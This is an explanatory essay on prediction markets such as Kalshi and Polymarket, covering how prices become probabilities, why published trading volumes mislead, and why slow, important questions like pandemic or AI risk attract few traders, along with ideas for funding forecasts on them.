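# Why forecasting effort goes to entertaining questions, and how to fund the neglected ones

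## How forecasting platforms work and where their money goes

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Since the payout depends only on the event, people read the price as a probability. Economists at the University of Iowa have run small prediction markets on US elections since 1988, mainly for research. The industry of 2026 is far larger and mostly commercial. The two leading companies are Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain and does most of its business outside US regulation. Their combined trading rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, according to a Pew Research Center analysis, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026).

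Most of that growth came from sport. Traders put very little money into questions that a health ministry or an AI regulator might want answered, such as the chance of a new pandemic within ten years. Sponsors interested in these questions have tried several ways of paying for forecasts. Judging those attempts requires knowing how prices form and what the published trading totals include.

### From a price to a probability

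A prediction market contract might pay $1 if some event happens by the end of the year. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* gives the usual interpretation, that a "yes" contract priced at 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Someone who thinks the true chance is 55% expects to gain 15 cents on every "yes" contract they buy at 40 cents. Someone who thinks it is 30% can buy "no" at 60 cents, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, and expects to gain 10 cents. Each purchase pushes the price towards the buyer's estimate, and trading stops when nobody with money to trade sees a gain worth taking. The price is therefore a compromise among traders' estimates, weighted by how much each trader was willing to stake. Fees or a long wait for the payout can keep it away from what even the best-informed traders think.

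Buyers and sellers meet in an order book, the list of offers waiting for someone to accept them. Suppose the best standing bid is 38 cents for 150 contracts, while sellers ask 42 cents for 200 contracts, 45 for the next 300 and 52 for the 500 after that. A person who wants 1,000 contracts at once must buy at all three prices, paying $479 in total. The last contract costs 52 cents, so the purchase moves the apparent probability from about 40% to about 52%. Traders don't need to own a contract beforehand. If one trader bids 42 cents for "yes" and another bids 58 cents for "no", the exchange collects the combined dollar and issues one contract of each kind.

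A market maker is a person or program that keeps standing offers to both buy and sell. It might buy at 38 cents, sell at 42 and keep the difference, but it loses money when the other trader is better informed. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts that posted standing offers supplied 84.1% of the volume on that side of the trade. Whether a question has a usable market therefore depends heavily on a few professionals, who presumably prefer markets full of recreational traders, people who trade for enjoyment and accept an expected loss.

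A book with few offers is thin, and the price in a thin market can stay wrong because correcting it pays almost nothing. Suppose the true chance in the example is 30%. A trader who knows this can sell to the bids for 150 contracts at 38 cents, for an expected gain of 8 cents each, or $12. That has to cover the research, the fees and the months when the stake is tied up. With a thousand times as many bids at that price, the expected gain would be $12,000.

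*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites an experiment on Manifold, a site that uses play money, in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, and moved them more in markets with fewer traders and less volume. Random trades carry no information, so the whole effect was error that other traders didn't correct. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compared live prices on Kalshi with a win probability computed from public information. When striking news arrived in a thin market, the price moved in the right direction but not far enough, and then kept drifting. Other studies suggest that a trader who pushes a price away from the truth can attract informed traders, who profit by pushing it back. But this only works if informed traders are watching the market, and few will be with $12 on offer.

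### Platforms without cash at stake

Metaculus, the best-known site without stakes, has no trading. Users enter probabilities, which they can revise at will, and receive scores after the question is resolved, meaning that its written rules have been applied to decide what happened. The site combines the entries into a community forecast. A question about 2040 can get forecasts there without buyers, sellers or deposits, but forecasters earn little more than reputation for answering it. Manifold is a market that uses play money. Anybody can write a question, and a program acts as market maker so that people can trade even when a question has few users. A forecasting tournament has a fixed list of questions and a fixed period, and ranks or pays entrants by accuracy. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran the most famous one from 2011 to 2015, in which researchers first identified "superforecasters",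 people with unusually accurate records.

The important difference between tournaments and exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket is who pays the winners. In a tournament, the sponsor does. On an exchange, the losing traders do, after the exchange takes its fee, so a skilled trader needs someone on the other side who is wrong or does not mind losing.

It is not settled whether cash makes forecasts better. The studies that *Crowds Believe in You* reviews found that play-money markets did about as well as real-money ones on sport, while real money did better on some other events. They also found Manifold's prices about as well calibrated as those of traditional platforms. When prices are well calibrated, events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Cash does not guarantee this. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket sit too close to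 50%, so a favourite priced at 70% often has a better than 70% chance of winning.

Researchers mostly compare forecasters using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

- Forecast 80%, and it happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Forecast 80%, and it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

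A lower Brier score is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q.

Most of the misreadings come from the second term, the part of the score that depends on the question itself. It is large for even contests and tiny for lopsided ones. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, scored Polymarket's prices on professional basketball games in the 2026 season at 0.2047 a day before the game and 0.1999 an hour before. Those scores are not much better than the score for always forecasting 50%, yet the prices were well calibrated, because basketball games are hard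 to predict. Scores on obscure questions can mislead in the opposite direction. Qin and Yang found that Polymarket markets with a wide gap between bids and offers had better Brier scores than others, and credited specialists who trade in niches. They may be right, but anyone can score well on an obscure question with an obvious answer.

The most reassuring result on Polymarket's accuracy calls for similar caution. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) studied 679 resolved markets from among the 1,000 largest and found that in 515 of them the price a week beforehand was within 25 points of the outcome. This measure counts any price between 25% and 75% as poor information, even when the uncertainty is justified. A 67% price on Donald Trump a week before the 2024 election counts as poor, though he won. The measure also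 makes markets on very unlikely outcomes look well informed. And, as the researchers acknowledge, the sample covers the platform's deepest markets, so it doesn't show that prices are accurate for a question that only forty people have traded.

### Where the money went in 2026

Radde's series starts at $0.8 billion a month in July 2024. The football World Cup drove volume to a record two years later. The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026) put trading on the final alone at about $1.9 billion on Kalshi. Weekly volume fell by about a quarter between late June and late August, according to *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* by DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto trading. Autumn volume may well have passed July's. DeFi Rate (2026), a site that follows the exchanges, reported $4.6 billion traded on nine of them in the 24 hours to 4 December,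 in the middle of the American football season. One day is a poor basis for estimating a monthly total, but if ordinary days come anywhere near that figure, the July record has been broken.

Sport, politics and cryptocurrency prices take nearly all of it, in proportions that depend on the platform and the season.

| Source | Coverage | Sports | Politics | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Kalshi, July 2024 to early May 2026 | 80% | 4% | 7% |
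| Pew Research Center | Polymarket, same period | 39% | 32% | 20% |
| Mancino and colleagues | Polymarket, January 2024 to March 2026 | 39.5% | 29.0% | 23.9% |
| DefiLlama | Both, 30 days to late August 2026 | 52.3% | 1.2% | 24.6% |

Mancino and colleagues found that sports, politics and crypto tags cover 92.4% of the dollars traders spent on Polymarket. The next twelve tags add 6.0%, which leaves less than 2% for every other subject. The August figures understate sport, because DefiLlama lists e-sports (8.3%) and combination bets (9.1%) separately. They also show how quickly trading on politics falls between elections. Politics had made up 90% of Kalshi's volume in October and November 2024, though Kalshi did not yet offer sport.

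Science and technology together came to $149 million in those 30 days, 0.8% of the total. Over the same period, Kalshi's customers traded $2.57 billion, about 17 times as much, on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall in the next 15 minutes.

### Why volume misleads

DefiLlama puts trading volume for July 2026 at $19.06 billion, while Radde puts it at $53 billion, almost three times as much. Both figures could be right, because volume has no agreed definition.

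Some of the older disagreement came from an error. Slivkoff (2025), in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, showed that Polymarket's public record logs each trade twice, once for the person who accepted the offer and once for the person who posted it. Many dashboards added the two, so a $4.13 sale appeared as $8.26. Slivkoff's firm, Paradigm, is an investor in Kalshi and so has a reason to understate its rival's volume, but others have reproduced the correction. Qin and Yang counted $60.9 billion of trading on Polymarket between November 2022 and April 2026 before removing the duplicate records and $28.6 billion after. Mancino and colleagues, who kept the record from each pair that Qin and Yang dropped, reached $28.4 billion for a shorter period, January 2024 to March 2026.

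Counting contracts at face value makes a bigger difference. Pew counts every contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever the buyer paid for it. In an example from O'Boyle (2026), *Kalshi's True Betting Handle Obscured*, a $10 bet at 10% odds adds $100 to Kalshi's volume, because the market maker puts up the other $90. The inflation is greater for less likely events, so combination bets, or combos, distort the totals most. A combo pays only if several things all happen, such as a team winning and its star scoring more than 20 points, and it usually costs a few cents per $1 of potential payout. El Safy, in *How big is Kalshi's combo parlay market really*, counted $14.0 billion of combos at face value since their launch in September 2025, for which customers had paid $1.42 billion.

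Each subject's share of volume also depends on how combos are counted. Kalshi's general counsel said in May 2026 that sport was down to about 70% of its volume. *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume?*, an industry newsletter, found that sport's share over the previous 30 days was 61% counting only single contracts and 87% with combos included. Counting combos as sport is reasonable, because 99.89% of the individual bets in El Safy's sample of 135,426 open combos were on sport.

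Wash trades, which people make with themselves to appear active or earn rewards, transfer no risk. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites an estimate by Sirolly and colleagues that a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looks like wash trading. Qin and Yang found none in the typical market in any category, but both results can be true if wash trading is concentrated in a minority of markets.

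Even if trading volume were counted accurately in cash, it would favour fast questions over slow ones. A person can bet the same $100 on a game every night for a month and generate $3,000 of volume, while $100 bet on the 2028 election and held until the result generates only $100. Pew Research Center followed nearly 12,000 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in mid-2026. Those that mainly traded sport made a median of 69 trades, and those that mainly traded politics made 13. Open interest, the money in contracts still awaiting a result, is a fairer measure for slow questions. The Block put it at about $2 billion at the start of July and $1.2 billion at the end, in a month when volume passed $50 billion.

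### What makes a question neglected

A question is neglected if its answer would matter to decisions but it gets little money or attention. Identifying neglected questions therefore requires an estimate of importance as well as a measure of effort, such as volume.

Importance here means the value of a better probability to somebody who has to act. Suppose a health ministry can spend $100 million on a stockpile that would prevent a $2 billion loss in a pandemic. It should buy if the chance of a pandemic is above 5%, but it currently believes the chance is 4%, so it does not. Careful forecasting would move its estimate to either 7% or 1%, with equal likelihood. At 7%, it would spend the $100 million and avoid an expected loss of $140 million, saving $40 million. At 1%, it still would not buy. The forecast therefore has an expected value of $20 million, and if the world spends $20,000 on that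 question, it is neglected. If careful forecasting could move the estimate only between 3.5% and 4.5%, the ministry would never buy, and the forecast would be worth nothing to it, even though a pandemic would cause a $2 billion loss.

Trading volume doesn't capture all forecasting effort. Monthly US inflation accounts for little of the trading on Polymarket, but that alone doesn't make it neglected, because the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes a running estimate of it. Jia and colleagues found that the market's implied figure beat that estimate in some months but not in others. Many questions about AI or pandemics have no such public estimate, though private analysts may be doing work on them that isn't public.

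### Dull, slow and hard to resolve

Markets can neglect an important question because it bores people, takes years to settle, or has no clear way of being settled. Each of these problems can occur without the others, but people who complain about the neglect tend to give only one explanation.

Inflation figures bore most people, but an official source publishes them every month. Jia and colleagues counted 150,981 trades over 13 months in 76 Polymarket contracts on inflation. According to DefiLlama, a single mixed martial arts fight drew 140,885 trades on Kalshi in 30 days.

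A long horizon, the time between a forecast and its resolution, does not by itself keep traders away from an exciting question, even though their money earns little while they wait. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, found that $3.1 billion had already been traded on the 2028 US presidential race by early November 2026, two years before the vote, compared with $2.7 billion on the midterms that had just taken place. Long horizons may still put off those who trade for profit.

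Difficulty of resolution is harder to see in the data, because platforms mostly list questions they can settle. Jia and colleagues found 4,334 formal disputes on Polymarket against more than 2.1 million proposed outcomes, about one in 500. Games have official results and Bitcoin has a published price, but a question like "Will advanced AI leave democracies weaker by 2035?" can't be settled until someone defines "weaker". A question's subject is a poor guide to how easily it can be settled. In December, DeFi Rate's front page carried a market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the year, which is quick to resolve, popular and of little use to a regulator.

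## The view that slow questions attract no traders unless someone pays

Someone who trades for profit needs other people who are willing to lose, and collects only when the question is settled. Slow policy questions attract few willing losers and take a long time to settle. Whitaker and Mazlish (2024), in *Why prediction markets aren't popular*, built the best-known explanation of the neglect on these problems. They argued that markets were scarce because demand was low, not because of American gambling law, which many enthusiasts blamed at the time. US law already allowed most of the contracts these enthusiasts wanted, they wrote, and Britain, where betting on elections and sport is legal, had few markets on anything else. In their view, a wide range of important topics would have liquid markets, where people can trade large sums without moving the price far, only with a subsidy, which would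 usually cost more than other ways of getting a forecast.

### Savers, gamblers and informed traders

Savers buy shares to build wealth, and those who own a broad mix can expect to gain over the decades because companies use shareholders' money to produce things and share the proceeds. A prediction market only moves money from losers to winners, minus a fee, so pension funds have no reason to trade in one. The absence of savers affects prices, because in the stock market savers buy without worrying much about small mispricings, and informed traders make a living by correcting them.

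Gamblers accept an expected loss, but they want a quick result and an event that other people are following too. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 staked on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a match between Francesco Maestrelli and Pierre-Hugues Herbert in the Napoli Cup, a tournament with nobody in the world's top 86. The comparison favors their argument a little, since the Napoli match was already being played and people had until July to bet on Wimbledon. It still suggests that gamblers put off slow bets even on famous events, as does the 2020 US presidential election, where 42% of the trading before the vote came in the final week.

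That leaves informed traders, whom the essay calls sharps. Their profits grow with the size of the market. A 1% edge on $1 billion is worth $10 million, twice as much as a 10% edge on $50 million, so the profits from a small market can't pay for serious research. Trading only with one another doesn't help them either, because of what economists call the no-trade theorem.

Suppose a contract on a pandemic trades at 4 cents and two analysts both think 4% is about right. One of them then offers to buy 10,000 contracts at 6 cents. The other could sell at an apparent profit of 2 cents each, but she reasons that the buyer has probably learned something, so she raises her own estimate and declines. If all the traders are rational, all of them know it, and they began with the same beliefs and no risks to insure against, nobody trades, because every offer gives the other side a reason to refuse it.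 Whitaker and Mazlish call this an unrealistic limit, because real traders often think they are better than the person opposite, but they expect a market to drift towards it as the gamblers and savers leave. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with most of this and pointed out in *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024) that recreational traders also depend on informed ones, feeling safe because informed traders keep the odds roughly fair.

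Professionals trade with one another in enormous volume in currencies, options and insurance, which is the obvious objection to this view. Whitaker and Mazlish answer that much of this trading is hedging, which means taking a position that pays out when the rest of one's business suffers. An exporter who hedges against a fall in the dollar gives up some expected return for protection, and the bank on the other side earns it, so both are better off. Prediction markets could serve the same purpose, but Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that many firms want to insure against a particular law or court ruling. Firms care about its effect on share prices or interest rates, which they can already hedge. In 2024 Kalshi's three most popular contracts were all on US interest rates, which people could already trade in futures markets.

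Evidence since then is mixed. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, reported that hedge funds are testing models on the exchange and that brokers are arranging real hedges there. But according to an economist she cited, parlays, or combination bets, appear to drive most of the growth. If so, the professionals came mostly to profit from recreational bettors, as the essay's theory predicts.

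### Who would pay for a public price

A sponsor could replace the missing gamblers by agreeing to lose money. But anybody can read a market price, and even if a platform sold access to its prices, subscribers could pass them on. People who benefit from a forecast can therefore leave others to pay for it, which economists call the free-rider problem.

Free riding prevents funding only where the benefit is spread so thinly that no single reader would cover the cost. The health ministry in the earlier example stood to gain $20 million from a better pandemic forecast, so it should be glad to spend $20,000 on one even if every other government reads the result for free. But the benefit may well be too thinly spread for questions about AI or climate, whose answers matter a little to thousands of organisations.

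So the essay needs a further claim, that institutions already buy as much forecasting as they want. Governments have intelligence agencies and companies have consultants, who also give their reasons and explain how the answer would change if the client acted differently. A single price doesn't provide either. A client will often act the same way at 60% as at 63%, so extra accuracy may be worth little. Whitaker and Mazlish add that if people wanted more forecasting, private firms would have taken it up faster. One of Gelman's readers rightly objected that private firms undersupply anything they can't charge for, so their slowness is not evidence that people have enough. Another pointed out that even a small shop faces many uncertainties that no existing institution has looked into.

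Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has traded in prediction markets and run them, arrived at a similar diagnosis from practice. He lists five things a market needs:

- rules that cover every possible outcome;
- a quick payout;
- a good chance that the question will resolve at all, since traders resent having their stakes returned after months with nothing to show for it;
- not too much information in the hands of insiders, who scare everyone else away;
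- people who care about the question and disagree about it, which in practice means that someone at the table is a sucker.

A basketball game meets all five conditions, but a contract on whether a laboratory leak will cause a pandemic by 2035 fails most of them. Investigators might never agree on the origin, the payout could be nine years away, laboratory staff would know first, and hardly anyone would trade it for fun. Mowshowitz thinks a large enough subsidy can make up for much of this.

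### The cost of waiting

To put numbers on the second condition, suppose an event has a true chance of 2% and resolves in five years. Stakes earn nothing in the meantime, savings earn 4% a year, and every informed trader knows the 2% figure. A NO share has a 98% chance of paying $1. A dollar in savings grows to 1.04⁵, or about $1.217, over five years, so the NO share is worth 0.98/1.217 today, or about 80.5 cents. A YES share is worth 0.02/1.217, or about 1.6 cents.

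Now suppose YES trades at 10 cents, five times too high. To push the price down, somebody has to buy NO at 90 cents and wait five years for an expected 98 cents. The same 90 cents would grow to almost $1.10 in a savings account, so an informed trader leaves the price alone. Buying NO beats saving only when NO costs less than 80.5 cents, so YES must cost more than 19.5. Buying YES beats saving only when it costs less than 1.6 cents, so nobody gains by correcting a YES price between 1.6 and 19.5 cents.

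In general, if the true chance is q, the interest rate is r and the wait is T years, the YES prices that nobody gains by correcting run from q/(1+r)^T to 1 − (1−q)/(1+r)^T. The width of this range is 1 − 1/(1+r)^T, so it depends on the wait and the interest rate and has nothing to do with the event. For a 2% event with savings at 4%:

| Time to resolution | Value of a NO share today | YES prices that nobody gains by correcting |
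|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97.7 cents | 2.0 to 2.3 cents |
| 1 year | 94.2 cents | 1.9 to 5.8 cents |
| 2 years | 90.6 cents | 1.8 to 9.4 cents |
| 5 years | 80.5 cents | 1.6 to 19.5 cents |
| 10 years | 66.2 cents | 1.4 to 33.8 cents |

For an event with an even chance, the five-year range is 41.1 to 58.9 cents, centred on the true probability. For a rare event, almost all of the range lies above the true probability, because a sceptic has to tie up nearly a dollar per contract and a believer only a few cents. The economist Werner Antweiler modelled this asymmetry in 2012 and concluded that long waits pull prices towards 50%.

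The price may still be right. The arithmetic shows only that informed traders won't move it, so other traders will set it, and on a question about a catastrophe those may be people who like cheap bets with big payouts. A ministry can therefore learn very little from a price of 15 cents on a five-year catastrophe question, because that price is compatible with any true chance from zero to about 18%.

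Traders can normally avoid a long wait by selling early, but that doesn't help the sceptic here. After a year the NO share is worth 83.8 cents, so someone who paid 90 can sell without a loss only if a buyer makes the same mistake or news raises the price. On a few questions, such as those about human extinction, even waiting indefinitely doesn't help.

### Interest on open positions

Suppose the exchange pays 4% a year on stakes. A trader who buys NO earns 4% a year on the purchase price and still expects 98 cents at the end, while a saver earns the same 4% and gets the original sum back. The interest cancels out, so buying NO is worthwhile at any price below 98 cents, and buying YES at any price below 2 cents. The range of prices at which neither is worthwhile shrinks to a single point, the true chance of 2%.

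Both large exchanges now do something like this. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced 4.05% on cash and open positions from 10 October 2024. By early December 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.50%, to US users only, on average balances of at least $250. In the five-year example, with savings still at 4%, that rate would leave a range of about 1.9 to 4.6 cents. That is much better than 19.5 cents, though a price of 4.6 cents is still more than double the true probability. The interest makes less difference to professionals with better uses for their money. A fund that can earn 10% a year elsewhere would leave YES alone until its price passed about 30 cents, compared with 39 without interest.

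Polymarket pays a 4.00% "holding reward" from its own treasury, and only on events it selects. Its published list had 13 events: four on the 2028 US presidential race, three on the 2026 midterms, five on whether a national leader would leave office before 2027, and one on a ceasefire in Ukraine. Nine would be over by the end of 2026, and none concerned disease, climate or technology. In principle, an exchange could pay interest on every question without a sponsor. According to Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens*, a full dollar backs each pair of YES and NO shares, and an exchange that kept those dollars in Treasury bills could pass on the yield.

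Traders who earn interest on a position still bear its risk. Maresca (2026) points out in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that the exchanges calculate interest on a position's current market value, so someone who pays $500 for contracts whose price then halves earns interest on $250.

Kalshi is also trying to reduce the stake itself. *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that its clearing house, which holds traders' money until contracts settle, asked US regulators to let a few large traders put up less than the full amount on some contracts. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) also reports that only some bets would qualify. If a sceptic in the five-year example had to put up only a fifth of the price, the range would end at about 6 cents even without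 interest. But a contract on a sudden catastrophe can jump from 2 cents to $1 overnight, and the sceptic would then owe far more than the deposit before the clearing house had time to ask for more. Long-run catastrophe questions, which would gain the most from smaller deposits, are therefore among the hardest to offer them on safely.

### Errors in long-dated prices

If waiting distorts prices, the errors should grow with the time left until expiry. Page and Clemen found this pattern in a 2013 study, summarised by Maresca, of more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Prices were fairly accurate close to expiry. More than 100 days out, they were wrong by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points at prices of 20 and 80 cents. As Antweiler predicted, contracts on unlikely events cost too much and those on likely events too little.

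*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found the same pattern in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It summarises the error as a slope, where 1 means prices match how often events happen and a higher number means prices are too close to 50%. Averaged over subjects, Kalshi's slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. At 1.32, events priced at 20 cents happen about 14% of the time. In sport, the slope rises from 1.04 two to seven days ahead to 1.74 more than a month ahead, when events priced at 20 cents happen about 8% of the time.

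The cost of waiting can explain only part of this. Political prices on Kalshi were slightly more compressed two to seven days before resolution (1.83) than more than a month before (1.73), and nobody loses meaningful interest in a week. Sport fits the theory even less well. Kalshi started paying interest before it offered any sport, yet its long-dated sports prices were still badly off. Perhaps informed traders want much more than 4%. Or perhaps fans overpay for long shots months ahead and too few professionals take the other side, which would fit the essay's argument better than the cost of waiting does.

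When Maresca wrote in February 2026, few long markets that paid interest had run from start to finish, so he simulated them. Ten copies of an OpenAI language model, GPT-5.2, traded in each market with $10,000 apiece. Each copy saw its own 200 random draws, which gave it a good estimate of the event's true probability. That probability was always 5% or 95%, though the traders didn't know this. The event resolved in either four days or two years, with or without interest on positions, and he ran each combination 100 times.

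| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Interest removed about 83% of the error that the longer wait had added. But the wait had added only 0.72 points, compared with about 6 predicted by an extension of Antweiler's model, and Maresca suggests that earlier work overstated the problem. The design probably explains much of the difference, because all ten traders in each market were well informed and nobody was pushing the price away from the truth. With a two-year wait and a 5% chance, traders have no incentive to correct any YES price from 4.6 to 12.2 cents, but a gambler would have to push it to 12. The more useful result is that the share of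 wealth traders committed fell from three quarters to a sixth, which indicates how little money would be available to resist a gambler.

### The 2028 presidential race

The 2028 US elections have already attracted more trading than the 2026 midterms, which is evidence against the view that slow questions attract no traders. In Radde's breakdown by office, all but about $0.5 million of the 2028 trading was on the presidency. Races for Congress on the same day, with equally clear results, had attracted $470,483. The exchanges have presumably listed few of those races so far, but they list what they expect people to trade. Traders wait equally long for both kinds of result, so fame must account for most of the difference.

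Traders on famous questions also have a shorter wait in practice, because they can sell when news moves the price. *AOC and Ossoff Overtake Newsom in 2028 Democratic Presidential Nominee Prediction Markets* (Evans, 2026) reports that by late August, $194 million had been traded on Kalshi and nearly $1.3 billion on Polymarket on who would be the Democratic nominee. As the title suggests, the lead had just changed, and somebody who bought Jon Ossoff contracts early could sell them at a profit that summer without waiting for 2028. A contract on a pandemic within ten years might go months without any news that moves its price, so its holders would have to wait for it to resolve.

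A defender of the essay could answer that somebody is paying, because the main 2028 questions on Polymarket all earn the 4% reward. Some of the trading does look like a response to it. On PolymarketScan's *Presidential Election Winner 2028*, the contract with the most volume is on the basketball player LeBron James, with $48.1 million traded at a price of 0.6 cents. Together with the sports commentator Stephen Smith and Kim Kardashian, he accounts for 40% of the $238 million traded on the event. A person who buys NO on James for 99.4 cents collects 4% a year at almost no risk. The prices also fit this explanation. Without the reward, a candidate with no chance could trade at up to about 7.5 cents, because traders would have to tie up their money for two years to profit from correcting the price. These three trade below 1 cent.

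But the same volume could come from people buying YES as a joke, at 60 cents for a $100 payout. Struct's *Will LeBron James win the 2028 US Presidential Election?* puts the contract's volume at $22.0 million among 22,879 traders, less than half of PolymarketScan's figure, so neither total is reliable enough to show which explanation is right. Polymarket could test whether the reward drives the volume by stopping it on one 2028 market and keeping it on another.

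Interest alone is not enough to draw traders to slow questions. Kalshi pays the same rate on a dull question as on the presidency, and people still choose to trade the presidency. Interest may well have enlarged the 2028 markets, but traders had already put $7.96 billion into the 2024 presidential race, most of it on Polymarket or on Kalshi when it had only just begun to pay interest.

### What grew after 2024

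Whitaker and Mazlish did not expect prediction markets to expand dramatically even if every legal obstacle disappeared. When they looked, only ten contracts on Kalshi had passed $100,000 in volume. Kalshi opened election markets that autumn and sport later, and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) puts the two exchanges' lifetime volume at more than $150 billion by April 2026. Their forecast of size was badly wrong, and the law mattered much more than they allowed. They had said that they might be wrong and would welcome the test.

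The essay's account of who trades, and why, has done much better, because gamblers did arrive and chose the kinds of market it said they like. TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026), from a company that sells market data, counts the dollars buyers paid, not face value. In the 30 days before the midterms, sport and e-sports made up 71% of Polymarket's trading and the midterms 3.4%. In the same month of 2024, elections had made up 77%. Over September and October, daily trading was 83% higher than a year earlier. Sport and e-sports rose from $18 million a day to $55 million, more than the total increase, while politics fell from $11.2 million a day to $6.8 million.

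Trading on the remaining subjects also grew, from almost nothing. In 2024 Kalshi's most popular contracts outside finance were on a room-temperature superconductor and on dismissed university presidents, with trading in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the 30 days to late August 2026, people traded $149 million on science and technology, hundreds of times as much. Some of that was presumably on questions no ministry would ask, but sponsors didn't pay for most of it.

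## The view that popular questions will bring traders to important ones

Sports fans may have unintentionally paid for that growth. An exchange that earns fees on basketball can afford to list questions about inflation or AI, and some of the people who came for the basketball may trade on those questions too. If enough of them eventually do, neglected questions won't need sponsors.

The economists who campaigned for prediction markets did not at first argue that popular questions would bring traders to important ones. In 2008 Kenneth Arrow, Robin Hanson, Justin Wolfers, Eric Zitzewitz and others published an article in *Science* asking US regulators to allow contracts on economically meaningful events. They expected these markets to leave out sport and suggested limiting each person to something like $2,000 a year, as the CNN reporter Allison Morrow recalls in *Economists have long pushed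 for prediction markets*. Some of them have since accepted fun bets. Hanson told Morrow that he doesn't mind the sports betting, and Zitzewitz said that the fun markets draw attention to more interesting ones, such as those on company earnings. But Wolfers told her this was "not the future any of us were hoping for".

### How popular bets could help

An exchange needs software, lawyers and a clearing house, which cost much the same whether it lists ten subjects or a thousand. Fees from sports trading can cover these costs. Kalshi's fees on sports contracts in 2025 were slightly more than one cent per dollar traded, and InGame, an industry news site, calculated that sport probably made up an even larger share of Kalshi's revenue than of its volume. At that rate, $1 billion of sports trading brings in more than $10 million, enough to pay people to write and settle many dull questions.

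Volume also attracts professional traders. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026) mentions that Jump Trading, a large trading firm, agreed to act as market maker on Kalshi and Polymarket in return for equity stakes. Jump presumably would not have made that deal with exchanges that listed only questions about inflation and disease. *Sports dominate prediction markets*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites research from Yale and the London Business School in which a small share of traders did much to bring prices to the right level, while everyone else supplied the liquidity.

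Popular questions may also give traders useful practice. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, found that more experienced traders on Google's internal market tended to trade against its pricing errors, and that people with poor results were less likely to come back. A person could learn to trade against such errors on football questions and then do the same on questions about interest rates.

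The legal part of the argument is weaker. It holds that if courts treat a contract on a football match as a financial instrument under federal law, a contract on a pandemic should be safe as well, but ON360 reports that federal appeals courts disagree with each other about sports contracts. One accepted Kalshi's case because games have economic consequences for sponsors, broadcasters and others. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that sports contracts are not swaps, the class of financial contract at issue, and that federal law does not override state gambling rules. Sports contracts also did not clear the way for serious ones, since Kalshi listed elections first. Hanson himself worries that a backlash will hold the industry back, and sport is a likely cause of one. Wolfers thinks there is a reasonable case for shutting the whole industry down if the alternative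 is unlimited gambling, because one or two in every hundred bettors may be compulsive.

The rest of the argument depends on recreational traders moving to serious questions, because professionals won't go there first. In the thin market described earlier, a trader who knew the true probability could expect to gain $12. A boom in basketball betting doesn't change that $12, but it raises what the same trader could earn by studying basketball. Growth in sports betting could therefore draw skilled traders away from serious questions, unless some of the fans also bet on those questions and give skilled traders money to win. Richard Hanania, a commentator who used to expect far more from prediction markets, thinks the result so far is a lot of suckers, a few large winners and little betting on fundamental questions.

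### Hedgers in place of gamblers

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has invested in Polymarket, accepts that somebody has to lose money to the informed traders, but he doesn't want it to be gamblers. The Block reports that in February 2026 he called the industry's reliance on sport and short-term crypto prices "unhealthy". He argued that a platform that depends on people with "dumb opinions" has a reason to encourage such opinions.

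He proposed replacing them with people buying insurance. Exchanges would list contracts on price indices for each kind of good and service in each region. A language model on the user's own device would analyze that person's spending and choose a basket of contracts to match it.

Suppose a tenant fears a jump in rents, and a contract pays $1 if the local rent index rises by more than 8% in the coming year. The true chance is 10%. She buys 1,000 contracts at 12 cents each, for $120. On average she gets back $100, so the protection costs her $20, and if rents do jump she gets $1,000 towards her rent. The seller gains that $20 on average, so traders have a reason to study local rents and compete for it. A gambler could lose the same $20, but the tenant has a reason to buy again every year even if she knows the contracts are overpriced.

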